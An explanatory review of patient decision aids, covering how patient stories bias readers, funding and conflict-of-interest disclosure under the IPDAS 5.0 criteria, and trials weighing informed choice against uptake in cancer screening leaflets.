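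Psychologists have several explanations for the bias. One is transportation, in which the reader becomes absorbed in the story and stops examining it. *The Effect of Patient Narratives on Information Search*, a study that tracked people's eye movements as they used a breast cancer aid, adds that people generally rely more on individual cases than on statistics. Bekker and colleagues point out that a narrator mentions only the facts that mattered to their own choice, and these few facts are easier to process than a full comparison. Readers may also choose an option because they liked the person who chose it.

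Bekker and colleagues cite a 2008 systematic review by Winterbottom and others, which estimated that first-person stories are about twice as persuasive as third-person ones. The credibility of a story's source seems to matter less than it should. Shaffer and colleagues describe research in which people gave the same weight to stories about vaccine harm from an anti-vaccination website as to those from a neutral news site.

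### Outcome, experience and process stories

Shaffer and the psychologist Brian Zikmund-Fisher sorted patient stories into three types by content. The invented examples below concern a knee operation.

| Type | What it covers | Example | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | How things turned out | "A year later I'm playing tennis again." | This result is likely |
| Experience | What the illness or treatment is like | "For two weeks I slept downstairs and needed help to wash." | Everyone's recovery is like this |
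| Process | How the person decided | "I listed what I could no longer do and asked how many people get it back." | The narrator's priorities are the right ones |

Stories about outcomes are the riskiest kind to include in a decision aid, because readers may weigh them against the figures. The people telling them can also be sincere but wrong. When the US Preventive Services Task Force issued its advice on the blood test for prostate cancer, much of the backlash came from people who believed screening had saved their lives. A man whose tumour was found by screening and then treated can't know whether it would ever have harmed him, so his survival is weak evidence that the test helped.

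Shaffer and colleagues suggest that process and experience stories could suit a decision aid, while outcome stories designed to persuade may not. In a study of an aid for early breast cancer, process stories led people to spend longer searching the aid for information. Experience stories made people feel better informed and more confident in a hypothetical decision. The result for process stories is probably more encouraging, because people can feel better informed without knowing more.

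Process stories can show patients a poor way to decide, such as "I just did what my sister did." Gheondea-Eladi argues that aids should not suggest ways to avoid thinking a decision through, and that evaluators should check stories for such suggestions. The types of story are also hard to keep apart, since a patient who explains how she chose will usually mention whether she is glad of her choice. If an editor cuts that part, the developer is shaping the story.

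*Person-based co-design of a decision aid template* describes a cautious use of patient stories in an aid for people with a genetic risk of cancer. Patients on the project liked stories and found them reassuring, so the developers included process stories as an optional extra. They added pictures of the narrators to make the stories more realistic, but worried that readers would follow whichever narrator resembled them, and planned to switch to neutral drawings if interviews showed this happening.

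### What the experiments found

For the 2013 review, Bekker and colleagues found 13 studies that compared decision aids with and without a patient story. In all 13, people's judgements or decisions differed between the two versions, though most of the choices were hypothetical. Where both versions contained the same facts, people learned the same amount, although there were signs that those who saw stories remembered more later.

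One of the cleaner comparisons used two mammography videos with the same factual content. One video showed clips of 36 women talking about breast cancer, and an actress narrated the other. Women who watched the clips became more afraid of cancer, saw fewer obstacles to screening and were more interested in having it. That result would be useful to a screening programme, but it is a problem for a decision aid because only the presenters differed.

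Bekker and colleagues also describe two experiments that tested whether presenting the facts better can offset the effect of a story. In the first, by Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005), people read about treatments for angina, chest pain caused by narrowed arteries. Written anecdotes pushed readers towards the narrator's choice, and pictograms of the statistics helped to counter this. In the second, about two kinds of dialysis, a table summarising the options did not stop readers from following the narrator. Pictograms may counter stories better than tables do, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to tell.

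By 2021 there was much more research, though little of it concerned decision aids. Only 44 of the 170 new articles that Shaffer and colleagues found dealt even loosely with patients' decisions. Shaffer and colleagues took their main results on persuasion from other reviews. One pooled 74 studies with more than 7,000 participants and found that stories moved beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the view expressed in the story. Another found a small but significant effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

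Small effects on intentions may not change behaviour outside the laboratory. The same research team found that a story raised people's intention to have bowel cancer screening in one study, but found no difference in uptake when the English screening programme included a story with its invitations. Even the evidence from decision aids is less uniform than "all 13 studies" suggests. Bekker and colleagues counted an experiment on breast cancer surgery among the 13 because the story changed how people reasoned about the options, but Shaffer and colleagues list the same experiment as finding no effect on treatment preferences.

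There is even less evidence on whether stories improve decisions. *Features of Computer-Based Decision Aids* (Syrowatka, Kroemker and colleagues, 2016) compared computer-based aids with and without stories. Seven studies of aids with stories showed no greater gain in knowledge than eleven studies of aids without them. Stories were also associated with higher decisional conflict, a questionnaire measure of how unsure and unsupported people feel about a choice. The studies tested different aids for different decisions, so something other than the stories may explain the difference in conflict. Some added conflict might also be healthy if a story made people notice a real drawback.

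The experiment that comes closest to testing the mix of stories is by Witteman and colleagues, who showed people social media comments about home birth that either all took one side or reflected several views. One-sided comments changed people's attitudes, particularly when they included personal stories, and negative stories had more influence than positive ones. Mixed comments had no effect on attitudes or intentions. This supports showing a range of experiences, but it doesn't show what the range should be when one outcome is four times as common as the other.

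### One happy patient and one unhappy patient

Suppose a knee operation succeeds for 80 people in 100. A decision aid gives this figure and then includes stories from two patients, one delighted and one still in pain. The operation failed for half the patients described but only a fifth of all patients. A reader who goes by the stories will therefore think failure is two and a half times as common as it is, even though the page looks fair.

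The damage is worse when the aid compares options. If physiotherapy succeeds for 50 people in 100 and another treatment has a different success rate, but the aid tells one happy and one unhappy patient's story for each, the stories make the treatments look equally good and hide the difference the patient most needs to know about.

The obvious remedy is to match the stories to the results.

| Approach | Operation (80 in 100 succeed) | Physiotherapy (50 in 100 succeed) | What goes wrong |
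|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 1 happy, 1 unhappy | 1 happy, 1 unhappy | The treatments look equally good |
| In proportion | 8 happy, 2 unhappy | 5 happy, 5 unhappy | 20 stories, and rare harms disappear |
| No stories | None | None | Readers have to imagine what failure is like |

Proportionate stories match how often each outcome occurs, but 20 two-minute videos would take 40 minutes, and few people would watch them all. Those who stopped early would see whichever mixture came first. A complication that affects 1 person in 1,000 would need 1,000 stories to appear in proportion, so in practice nobody would describe it, however serious it was.

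The ratio may still give the wrong impression if readers give bad experiences more weight, as they did in the home birth experiment. If each unhappy story counted double, 8 happy and 2 unhappy patients would feel like 8 and 4, a success rate of 67%. One happy and one unhappy patient would feel like 33%. The doubling is hypothetical, and the real weight probably varies by reader, so a developer can't correct for it by adding happy patients.

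It is also unclear which outcome the mix of stories should reflect, such as patient satisfaction or surgical success. A patient whose operation failed may be glad she tried it, and one whose knee healed may feel that the recovery wasn't worth it, so developers who choose stories by satisfaction will get a different set from those who choose by surgical success. *Risks and Benefits of Web-Based Patient Narratives* cites research by Khangura and colleagues that found existing aids lean towards satisfied patients. That could mislead readers about every option.

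Leaving stories out keeps the numbers accurate, but readers then have to imagine the outcomes themselves. If an operation fails for 20 in 100 people, one reader will picture failure as needing a wheelchair and another as having a slight ache, and both will misjudge the risk. Some will also look for stories online, where nobody has selected them for balance. The developer can reduce this problem by describing the range of outcomes: "Of the 20 people whose operation fails, most can walk but some need a second operation." An AI assistant can do the same, but it should not invent a patient, since the story would sway the reader as much as a real one without being based on a real case.

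If a developer wants to include stories, the best compromise is probably one experience story for each main outcome, with an icon array beside it. The array would show how common each outcome is, which the number of stories would not. The angina experiment gives some reason to think this would limit the bias, but readers may still remember the unhappy patient better than the 20 coloured figures in the array.

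### Why IPDAS 5.0 has no criteria for stories

None of the 71 criteria that Volk and colleagues published in 2026 deals specifically with stories. Personal stories were one of the 12 domains in the first vote on the standards, but Stacey and Volk report that this was the only domain left out of the original checklist, "given conflicting evidence". The organisers of that vote advised developers to avoid stories until researchers understood their effects better, because readers might identify with the narrator.

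Fifteen years of further research did not resolve the conflict. Shaffer and colleagues disagreed among themselves about the value of stories, but concluded by consensus that the evidence did not support requiring them in decision aids. They argued that some stories bias and persuade people, and that developers have no standard method for collecting and editing them. Developers have to decide whose voices to include, whether to quote them word for word, and how each story should end.

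This is a good answer to whether every aid needs stories, but it doesn't settle what an aid with stories should do. IPDAS already has criteria only for screening aids, so it could also have criteria only for aids with stories. Some appraisers have used such checks, asking whether the stories cover both good and bad experiences, whether the aid reports any payment or other motive for taking part, and whether the patients consented. Gheondea-Eladi proposes checking that the stories as a set do not steer readers towards one option.

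Without such checks, raters have to rely on the general balance criterion. A strict rater could use it to fail an aid with five satisfied surgical patients and none who chose physiotherapy. The aid with one happy and one unhappy patient would probably pass. To fail it, a rater would have to compare the stories with the success rate printed beside them.

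## Funding and conflicts of interest

A developer who wanted more people to choose a knee operation could interview ten patients and publish only the three happiest accounts. Readers would not learn about the other seven, and even a careful rater might not suspect anything. Both would have reason to be suspicious if they knew that a maker of artificial knees had paid for the aid. IPDAS has therefore had criteria on funding since its first checklist, but IPDAS 5.0 requires only that an aid disclose conflicts of interest, not that it be free of them.

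### What IPDAS 5.0 requires and what it recommends

A conflict of interest arises when a secondary interest, such as money, tends to distort professional judgement about a primary one, such as patients' welfare. Disclosing a conflict tells the reader about it but leaves it in place, while avoiding one means refusing the money or leaving the conflicted person off the team. The 2005 checklist asked only for disclosure.

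| Subject | 2005 checklist | IPDAS 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Money for development | Report the source | Report it clearly, e.g. prominently and in plain language (essential) |
| Money from a source that gains or loses by patients' choices | No criterion | Report that there was none (enhancing) |
| Authors and their affiliations | Report whether they gain or lose by patients' choices | Report that none of them do (enhancing) |
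| Money for copying and distribution | Report the source | Report it clearly (enhancing) |

A drug company might fund one aid and disclose this on the first page, while a university funds another and does not disclose it. The company's aid would meet the essential criterion on funding, and the university's would fail it. The company's aid would fail the enhancing criterion on funding from interested parties, but developers do not have to meet that criterion.

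Under the 2005 checklist, an author with shares in the drug company could satisfy the criterion in the third row by disclosing them. IPDAS 5.0 gives credit only to authors who can report that they have no such interest. Oddly, this means a shareholder gains nothing by disclosing, and an aid can meet all ten essential criteria without mentioning the shares.

Much of the new wording comes from *Disclosing conflicts of interest in patient decision aids* (2013). Barry, Chan and colleagues wanted funding statements to appear "prominently and in plain language", meaning next to the clinical information, in a similar font and without jargon. They also considered disclosure insufficient and proposed a criterion that developers have taken no money from companies that sell the tests or treatments their aid covers.

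IPDAS 5.0 adopted that proposal as an optional criterion and widened it to any funding source that gains or loses by the patient's choice. This could include a hospital that earns money from an operation, an insurer or public health service that saves money when patients decline it, or an AI company that sells advertising to drug makers. On a strict reading, many publicly funded aids would also fail the criterion, which is a fair reason to keep it optional.

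*Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Health and Medicine* (Thompson, Paskins and colleagues, 2021), the latest IPDAS review of the subject, criticised the older criteria as vague. "Affiliations" could mean employers, relatives or professional societies, and "gain or lose" might not be limited to money. IPDAS 5.0 still uses both phrases. The older criteria also gave no period for which authors should declare interests.

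### Who makes decision aids and who pays

The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Information About Decision Aid Developers* counts publicly available aids by producer, with a total of about 250 as of May 2025. Healthwise, a large producer of health information, made 88 of them, followed by NHS England with 15 and Université Laval and the University Hospital of North Norway with 14 each. Most of the rest come from universities, hospitals and government bodies. No drug or device manufacturer appears under its own name, but the list does not show who funded each aid.

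EBSCO sells Option Grids, one-page tables that compare treatments, and its *Option Grid Take Away Guide* describes them as "developed without conflicts of interest". Glyn Elwyn and Marie-Anne Durand, who developed the grids, receive royalties and consulting income from EBSCO, according to the competing interests statement in *How to best convey continuous outcomes in patient decision aids* (2024). Both statements can be true if a conflict of interest means profiting from the patient's choice of treatment, because the royalties don't depend on which treatment the patient chooses. The royalties do give the developers a reason to want hospitals to buy more grids.

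Some of the people who write the rules have similar ties. Three of the 2013 review's six authors, including Barry, received salaries or honoraria from the Informed Medical Decisions Foundation. This non-profit earned royalties from Health Dialog, a for-profit company with which it produced decision aids. The review discloses these ties. Its proposed criterion is aimed at companies that sell treatments, so money from a company that only publishes decision aids would not breach it.

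Drug company funding raises a more direct problem. *Development of a patient decision aid for type 2 diabetes mellitus* (Shillington, Col and colleagues, 2015) describes a 25-minute online aid that compares six classes of additional drug for people whose blood sugar stays too high on metformin, the usual first drug. Janssen Scientific Affairs, part of a drug company, paid for the work and employed one of the four authors. Independent raters at Cardiff University gave the aid 88 out of 100 on the IPDAS instrument, the highest score they had awarded up to May 2014, with full marks for disclosure.

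The aid's only below-average mark was for probabilities, because it gave no figures for how often particular side effects occur. The developers say they left them out deliberately because each class contains many drugs. That is a reasonable explanation, and nothing in the paper shows that the aid favoured any class. But an industry-funded aid earned credit on the instrument for disclosure while lacking the information patients would need to weigh harms.

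One of the authors, Nananda Col, also sat on the IPDAS steering committee. In the 2013 review of balance, Abhyankar and colleagues list her as an adviser to Janssen and to Emmi Solutions, the company that turned the diabetes aid into video modules. Few people have expertise in decision aids, so a strict ban on conflicted authors would exclude some of the most experienced. Industry funding can also speed development. Shillington and colleagues took seven months to develop their prototype, and they argue that aids funded by large research grants often take years.

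Some developers rule out industry funding. According to its credits, one Mayo Clinic decision aid received no funding from for-profit healthcare, drug or device companies. Many producers have no policy on competing interests. For *Trustworthy Patient Decision Aids* (2016), Elwyn, Dannenberg and colleagues contacted 25 organisations, and only half of the 12 that supplied data had such a policy. Eleven never replied and two declined, so the true proportion may be lower.

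### Whether sponsors change what an aid contains

Thompson and colleagues set out to answer three questions, including what effects conflicts of interest have. They left that question for a later paper, so their 2021 review has no finding on whether sponsored aids differ in content from independent ones.

Barry and colleagues describe a review of 57 drug trials, which found that trials funded by manufacturers had more favourable results and that the quality of their methods did not explain the difference. Of 19 earlier reviews, 17 found a link between industry support and results that favoured industry. A decision aid can inherit this bias even if its developer is independent and summarises company trials accurately, and the aid's funding statement would not reveal it.

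In the closest experiment on patient materials, patients who read an industry-sponsored booklet about a rheumatoid arthritis drug were twice as likely to choose the drug as patients who read similar material in a neutral form (Kolonko, 2018, *The Impact of Pharma Info vs. Neutral Info on Patients' Drug Decisions*). Richard Martin, a rheumatologist at Michigan State University, blamed the positive testimonials in such booklets, according to The Rheumatologist. The booklet was promotional material, not a decision aid, so the result shows how a sponsor can influence patients' choices when no balance standard applies. A sponsor who had to meet the IPDAS criteria might have less room to slant the content.

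### Whether disclosure lets readers protect themselves

Disclosure protects patients only if the statement is true and readers notice it, understand it and correct for it.

Raters of decision aids accept funding statements as written, and Thompson and colleagues found no study that had checked whether one was accurate. Researchers have compared guideline authors' disclosures with public records of industry payments and found that up to 23% of the authors had left out at least one financial tie. Among conference speakers who had received payments, 33% had omitted or understated them. Both groups were disclosing to professionals who could look up the payments, which patients rarely do.

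In surveys that Thompson and colleagues collected, between 42% and 91% of people wanted doctors to tell at least some patients about their own ties, but in one of the surveys only 13% had ever looked for such information. Patients are more likely to notice a statement on the first page of an aid than one in a public database, which supports Barry's advice on prominence. However, they may not want it there. In a survey about decision aids, people slightly preferred disclosures in a supporting document.

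Readers can understand the significance of "Funded by Janssen" only if they know whether Janssen sells one of the drugs being compared. For this reason, Barry and colleagues wanted decision aids to explain how the funder's interests relate to the content. The disclosure at the end of the diabetes paper includes the company's name but not whether it makes any of the drugs compared.

Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a disclosure. In one survey, 72% to 74% of people thought surgeons with industry ties were the top experts in their field, and only 8% to 11% thought them less trustworthy. Some of these surgeons may well be top experts, since companies have reason to hire them. But a patient who takes a disclosure as a sign of expertise will trust the advice more. Thompson and colleagues warn that disclosure might increase trust in aids by authors with certain conflicts. They suggest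 that aids should also state how much money was involved and why it matters to the decision. In a study of payments to doctors, trust fell as the amount rose.

Correcting for a funder's bias is the hardest step, because a funding statement shows the probable direction of the bias but not its size. Suppose the maker of the invented heart drug pays for a leaflet that says the drug cuts heart attacks from 4 in 100 to 2 in 100, when the true figure with the drug is 3 in 100. A suspicious reader might guess 3, or just as easily 2.5 or 4. If the leaflet was accurate, any correction makes the reader's estimate worse.

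*Physicians' intentions and use of three patient decision aids*, a survey of 263 Canadian doctors, suggests that suspicion of a funder can have little effect on how people judge the content.

In *Physicians' intentions and use of three patient decision aids*, only 42% of the family doctors who assessed an aid on hormone replacement therapy agreed that vested interests had not influenced it, yet 95% called its information on the choices balanced. Of the lung specialists who assessed an aid on chronic lung disease, 70% agreed that vested interests had not influenced it, and 82% called its information balanced. The survey can't show that the family doctors made too little allowance for possible bias, because each specialty judged a different aid and the hormone aid may have been balanced.

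### Experiments on advisers who disclose

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that policy makers nearly always include disclosure among their remedies for conflicts of interest. The best-known evidence against relying on disclosure comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), which found that people generally discount biased advice too little even when they know about the conflict, and that disclosure can make the advice itself more biased.

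Advisers may give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest for two reasons. They may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they hear (strategic exaggeration). They may also feel that an honest warning entitles them to push harder (moral licensing). Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested both mechanisms in two further studies in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

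In an invented example of how the two effects combine, a jar holds $20 in coins. An adviser who has examined the jar earns more if a client who has not examined it guesses a high value.

| | Adviser's figure | Client subtracts | Client's guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict hidden | $24 | $1 | $23 | $3 too high |
| Conflict disclosed | $28 | $3 | $25 | $5 too high |

The client is more sceptical after the disclosure but ends up further from the truth, because the adviser's exaggeration grew by $4 and the client's discount by only $2. In general, the listener's error is the bias in the advice minus the amount the listener subtracts, so disclosure helps only if it raises the amount subtracted by more than it raises the bias.

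One reply is that real advisers have reputations to protect. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran an experiment in which advisers who had to consider their reputations told clients about the values of coin jars. They still concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, but that disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition probably protects patients less than it protects the clients in such experiments, because most people use a decision aid about a given operation once and never find out whether it misled them.

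Other experiments have found that disclosure works, or that feedback, penalties and social norms reduce its harmful effects. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the favourable experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A patient would find it much harder to discount the advice of a doctor who sincerely believes in a treatment that also pays well than to ignore a known liar.

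These experiments apply only partly to decision aids. A leaflet's author never meets the reader, other people usually review the text, and anyone can compare its figures with the published trials. These checks should limit exaggeration, though they would do less to stop an author choosing favourable stories. Patients may also feel insinuation anxiety, the worry that rejecting a doctor's advice after a disclosure will look like distrust, but this pressure is probably weaker for someone reading at home.

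The listener's failure to discount biased advice enough seems more likely to carry over, since it doesn't depend on how the adviser reacts. In their 2011 experiments, Cain and colleagues found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw unbiased advice beside it. A clinic that had to use a company's aid could therefore hand out an independent one on the same decision, although a clinic with an independent aid would have little need for the company's.

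### Evidence from decision aids themselves

Nobody has shown directly that disclosure in a decision aid reduces biased choices. Barry and colleagues searched ten years of research and found two relevant articles among 874 titles. One was the original IPDAS paper, and the other, on aids about amniocentesis (a prenatal test), recorded the disclosures but not their effect on decisions. Thompson and colleagues found five studies of decision aids, which measured only whether the aids contained the required statements. The essential criterion on funding therefore rests on practice elsewhere in medicine and on the view that patients have a right to know.

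That is enough to justify requiring a sentence that takes almost no effort to write. It is weak support for treating the sentence as a safeguard against harmful bias, which is the purpose of the essential tier. The case for avoiding funding from interested parties also lacks direct evidence, but it doesn't depend on what readers notice or how well they correct for a sponsor's influence.

Stricter conflict-of-interest rules are harder to enforce. Guideline developers have tried excluding people with conflicts from leadership, but none of the groups assessed in four studies had complied. Excluding a funder is easier than excluding an expert, because a developer who returns a company's money can keep the same team if someone else will pay for it.

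A trial could test funding disclosure in decision aids fairly cheaply. Researchers would write a balanced aid and a version slanted towards one drug, then give each to some readers with a clear funding statement and to others without one. A useful statement would bring the choices of people who read the slanted aid closer to those of people who read the balanced one. It would also have to leave the choices of people who read the balanced aid unchanged, because a warning that puts readers off accurate information would bias their decisions too.

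## Informed choice and uptake in cancer screening aids

A national screening programme that writes its own leaflet has an interest in what readers choose, even if nobody profits from it, because it aims for high uptake (the share of people offered a test who accept it). A decision aid is meant to support informed choice, a choice made with relevant knowledge and in line with the person's own values, whichever option they choose. Trials of cancer screening aids show that the same leaflet can succeed by one of these measures and fail by the other.

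### How researchers measure informed choice

The main trials use a classification that Theresa Marteau and colleagues devised for prenatal screening for Down's syndrome. Researchers test what people know about the screening, ask how they feel about having it, and record whether they have it. They then reduce each measure to one of two values.

| Knowledge | Attitude to the test | Takes the test? | Choice |
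|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Positive | Yes | Informed |
| Adequate | Negative | No | Informed |
| Adequate | Positive | No | Uninformed |
| Adequate | Negative | Yes | Uninformed |
| Inadequate | Either | Either | Uninformed |

*Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?*, a German trial report, acknowledges that the result depends on where researchers set the cutoff between positive and negative attitudes. In the Australian bowel screening trial described below, attitude scores ran from 6 to 30, and the researchers counted only scores of 27 or more as positive because 27 was the median. Someone who scored 25, well above the midpoint of 18, probably liked the idea of the test, but if she understood it and took it, the trial still recorded an uninformed choice. An Italian trial protocol, *Personalised informed choice on evidence and controversy on mammography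 screening*, sets the cutoff at 24, so a score of 25 would count as positive there.

In *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, Sprosen, Re and colleagues (2026) compared 16 systematic reviews and found no consensus on how to define or measure informed choice. One of those reviews counted 131 measures in 36 studies of cancer screening.

They also have to decide which knowledge is relevant. Stokholm, Kirkegaard and colleagues (2024) interviewed nine experts and 54 Danish citizens for *Perspectives of international experts and the Danish citizens on the ‘relevant knowledge’*. Both groups wanted simple figures and thought people should know that they could decline. The experts considered knowledge of harms essential, but only a minority of the citizens did, and many citizens found the harms hard to understand. More than nine in ten of the citizens had taken part in screening,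 so people who decline may see this differently.

### False positives and overdiagnosis

A false positive is a result that suggests cancer in someone who doesn't have it. The person has further tests, which may be invasive, and then learns that nothing is wrong. Overdiagnosis, also called overdetection, means finding a real cancer that would never have made the person ill. It is the more serious harm because it usually leads to unnecessary treatment, and the person will probably believe that screening saved their life.

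Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, chose ranges for these outcomes that were plausible for the current British breast, bowel and cervical cancer screening programmes. Their experiment concerned an unnamed cancer, so the figures are not estimates for any one programme.

| Out of 1,000 people over a lifetime of screening | Never screened | Regularly screened |
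|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with the cancer, apart from overdiagnoses | 50 | 44 to 50 |
| Die of the cancer | 10 | 3 to 10 |
| Overdiagnosed | 0 | 2 to 30 |
| Have a false positive | 0 | 200 to 500 |
| Have a false negative (a missed cancer) | 0 | 1 to 50 |

The ranges are wide enough to support very different choices, so a leaflet needs the figures for its own programme. A programme that prevents 7 deaths and overdiagnoses 2 people would be easy to recommend, but many people might reasonably decline one that prevents 3 deaths and overdiagnoses 30 people.

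Dennison and colleagues also point out that screening information tends to report benefits over the long term but harms over the short term, such as the chance of a false positive at each mammogram. If *p* is the chance of a false positive at one test, the chance of at least one in *n* tests is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, assuming that the results are independent. With an invented chance of 3 in 100 per test, a person who has ten tests over 20 years has about a 26 in 100 chance of at least one false positive. A leaflet that set "3 in 100" beside the deaths prevented over 20 years would make false positives look almost nine times rarer than they are over that period.

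### Criteria that apply only to screening

The three essential IPDAS 5.0 criteria for screening aids require an aid to explain overdiagnosis and the next steps after a test result, but not how common overdiagnosis and false positives are.

Of the two enhancing criteria on chances, one covers the chance of finding disease with and without screening, and the other covers the chances of true and false positives and negatives, with definitions. Suppose that 1,000 people have regular screening, 50 of them have cancer, the tests miss 10 of those cancers, and 300 people get a false positive. Of the 340 people with a positive result, only 40 have cancer. An aid could meet the essential criterion on next steps by explaining that a positive result leads to a colonoscopy, without mentioning that most people sent for one don't have cancer. For screening, that figure seems important enough to be essential,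 since people who don't know it may be terrified by a positive result.

### Trials of fuller information

Smith, Trevena and colleagues (2010), in *A decision aid to support informed choices about bowel cancer screening*, randomly assigned 572 Australians aged 55 to 64 with little formal education to receive either a decision aid or the national screening programme's booklet. Everyone received a kit for taking a stool sample at home. The aid showed outcomes per 1,000 people screened every two years for ten years, including deaths, false positives and missed cancers. The booklet included the claim that testing can "reduce your risk of dying from bowel cancer by up to one third" but gave no absolute figure for the benefit.

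| Outcome | Decision aid | National booklet |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate knowledge | 56% | 19% |
| Positive attitude (27 or more out of 30) | 51% | 65% |
| Completed the test within three months | 59% | 75% |
| Informed choice | 34% | 12% |

Compared with the booklet, the aid nearly tripled the share of informed choices but cut uptake by 16 percentage points, so the choice between them depends on whether the priority is patients' autonomy or the programme's uptake. Smith and colleagues put the benefit of screening at a few deaths prevented per 1,000 people screened over ten years. If the figure were 3, and the people who skipped this test also skipped the later ones, giving 2,000 people the aid instead of the booklet would lead to about 440 more informed choices and about one more death from bowel cancer.

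The aid increased informed choice only by increasing knowledge. Among people who passed the knowledge test, about six in ten in each group acted in line with their attitude. About half of the aid group would have done so even if attitudes and behaviour had been unrelated, so the aid doesn't seem to have helped people act on their values. Most of the knowledge gain was in the figures. Both groups scored about 3.5 out of 4 on the concepts, but the aid group scored 2.9 out of 8 on the figures, against 0.6 for the other group, whose booklet did not contain most of them. The experts Stokholm and colleagues interviewed thought it more important for people to understand the harms than to know their size, and by that standard the two groups were much closer.

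Relative figures make people more likely to accept a treatment, so the booklet's "one third" may have raised uptake above what a fair description would produce. The lower uptake with the aid therefore doesn't show that the aid put people off unfairly. Bekker (2010), in *Decision aids and uptake of screening*, suspected that it did. She suggested that the aid may have given too much space to risks compared with the value of preventing cancer, and that the effort of reasoning about a distasteful test may have reduced people's motivation. The booklets differed in too many ways for the trial to show which explanation is right.

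*Use of a decision aid including information on overdetection* (Hersch et al., 2015) reports a later Australian trial in which 879 women aged 48 to 50 received one of two decision aids about mammography. Both covered deaths prevented and false positives, but only one covered overdetection. About three weeks later, 24% of the women who had read about overdetection met the standard for informed choice, against 15% of the others. When only conceptual knowledge was considered, the shares were 50% and 19%. The women who had read about overdetection were also less likely to feel positive about screening (69% against 83%) or to intend to have it (74% against 87%).

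Two years later, the women who had read about overdetection still understood more, but their attendance was almost the same as that of the other women (55.1% against 56.0%), according to the follow-up report, *Informing women about overdetection in breast cancer screening*. The confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 8 points to a rise of 6, so a lasting fall as large as the 13-point drop in intentions is unlikely. Hersch and colleagues had classified choices by intention rather than behaviour, so some choices they counted as informed may not have matched what the women later did.

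People in the bowel trial received a kit at home, so they could act on the booklet almost at once, and the trial measured their behaviour within three months. Women in the breast trial had two years to decide about mammograms, during which invitations, doctors and friends could influence them. The difference in timing may explain why information lowered uptake only in the bowel trial, but so may the differences in tests and comparison leaflets. Programmes that fear a collapse in attendance can take some comfort from the breast trial, although it tested information on only one harm.

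Health promotion can also mean using information about harms to discourage tests that guidelines don't recommend. In Japan, many employers offer cancer tests to people younger than the guidelines advise. Sakai, Furuya and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Educational Videos in Encouraging Preferences for Guideline-Based Cancer Screening*, showed 1,200 workers one of three short videos on false positives, intended to persuade them to follow the guidelines. A video with charts had similar results to two that told a patient's story. Across all three, 91 people moved towards guideline-based screening and 57 moved away from it. The study had no group without a video, so the small net shift may not be due to the videos.

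### How much people weigh the harms

Dennison and colleagues used their ranges in a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between options with varying features so that researchers can infer how much each feature matters. Each of 1,018 British adults answered nine questions, choosing between two screening programmes and no screening. The adults came from two samples, one from a healthcare research network and one from a general survey panel.

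Deaths prevented accounted for 41% to 44% of the weight that people gave to the outcomes, and overdiagnosis for only 4% to 7%. According to the model's coefficients for the general panel, each additional death lowered a programme's appeal by 0.270 and each additional overdiagnosis by 0.006, so people on average treated one death as equivalent to about 45 overdiagnoses. In the healthcare network, they treated it as equivalent to about 25.

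These averages combine very different people. About two thirds strongly preferred screening and focused on deaths prevented. The model predicts that people in this group would choose screening even if it prevented no cancers or deaths and caused only harm, with a probability of at least 76% in one sample and 92% in the other. About a quarter weighed benefits against harms. The rest had less clear priorities.

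Most participants found the experiment difficult, and the researchers had removed three comprehension questions because they were driving people away. The researchers therefore can't tell whether people considered overdiagnosis unimportant or didn't understand it. The model predicted that between 9% and 50% of people would accept screening with the breast programme's outcomes, but about 70% attend. People's decisions evidently depend on more than the numbers, including trust in the health service and the reassurance of a clear result.

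Leaflets still need to include harms. The quarter who weigh harms need the figures, and most of the two thirds who don't would accept screening anyway. The Hersch trial also suggests that harms can affect intentions once a leaflet has explained them. The experiment does make it more plausible that bowel screening fell more because people learned that the benefit was a few lives per 1,000 than because they read about false positives, since deaths prevented may matter most to them.

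### Inform, promote or recommend

Smith and colleagues favour giving people balanced information, and guidance from Britain's General Medical Council supports them. Screening programmes approach healthy people who haven't asked for help, and a few of those people will have needless treatment as a result. Declining because the benefit is small is not an error that a better leaflet should correct. One objection is that information on harms may deter less-educated people more than others, which might widen the gap in cancer deaths. *Developing a Self-Administered Decision Aid for Fecal Immunochemical Test–Based Colorectal Cancer Screening* (Gabel, Kirkegaard and colleagues, 2018) reports that less-educated people in Denmark already take up bowel screening less often. Smith and colleagues tested only people with little education, so their trial can't show whether information on harms deters this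 group more than others.

Bekker argues that decision aids are for cases where the evidence doesn't identify a best option, patients' preferences are central, or the options carry serious risks. Stool testing reduces deaths from bowel cancer, so she would aim for "informed uptake", using a health promotion leaflet rather than a decision aid. She would describe the risks and benefits clearly, encourage people to take the test, and remove practical obstacles, perhaps by adding disposable gloves to the kit.

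| | Decision aid | Health promotion tool |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help people choose any of the options | Encourage an option that experts recommend |
| Success | More informed choices, whatever people choose | More people take the test and understand it |
| Presentation | Favours no option | Clear about harms, but encourages the test |
| Best suited to | Choices that depend on personal values | Large, proven benefit and small harm |

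Distinguishing promotional leaflets from decision aids is useful only if people can tell which kind they have. The IPDAS qualifying criteria don't separate the two, because a promotional leaflet can meet all of them. A programme that wants high uptake also has a reason to judge the benefit large and the harm small. An independent body should make that judgement, and the leaflet should state its purpose on the first page. *Overdetection in breast cancer screening*, which describes the development of the Hersch aid, similarly advises developers of decision aids to explain that the aim is informed choice.

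A leaflet can give a recommendation along with the facts. Gabel and colleagues found that some less-educated Danes wanted a clear recommendation and others wanted detailed information, so a leaflet offering only one would disappoint some of them. Readers also learn from a recommendation how experts weighed the evidence, which they can't easily work out for themselves. Many people take the invitation itself as an endorsement, so a neutral leaflet sent with a test kit doesn't come across as fully neutral.

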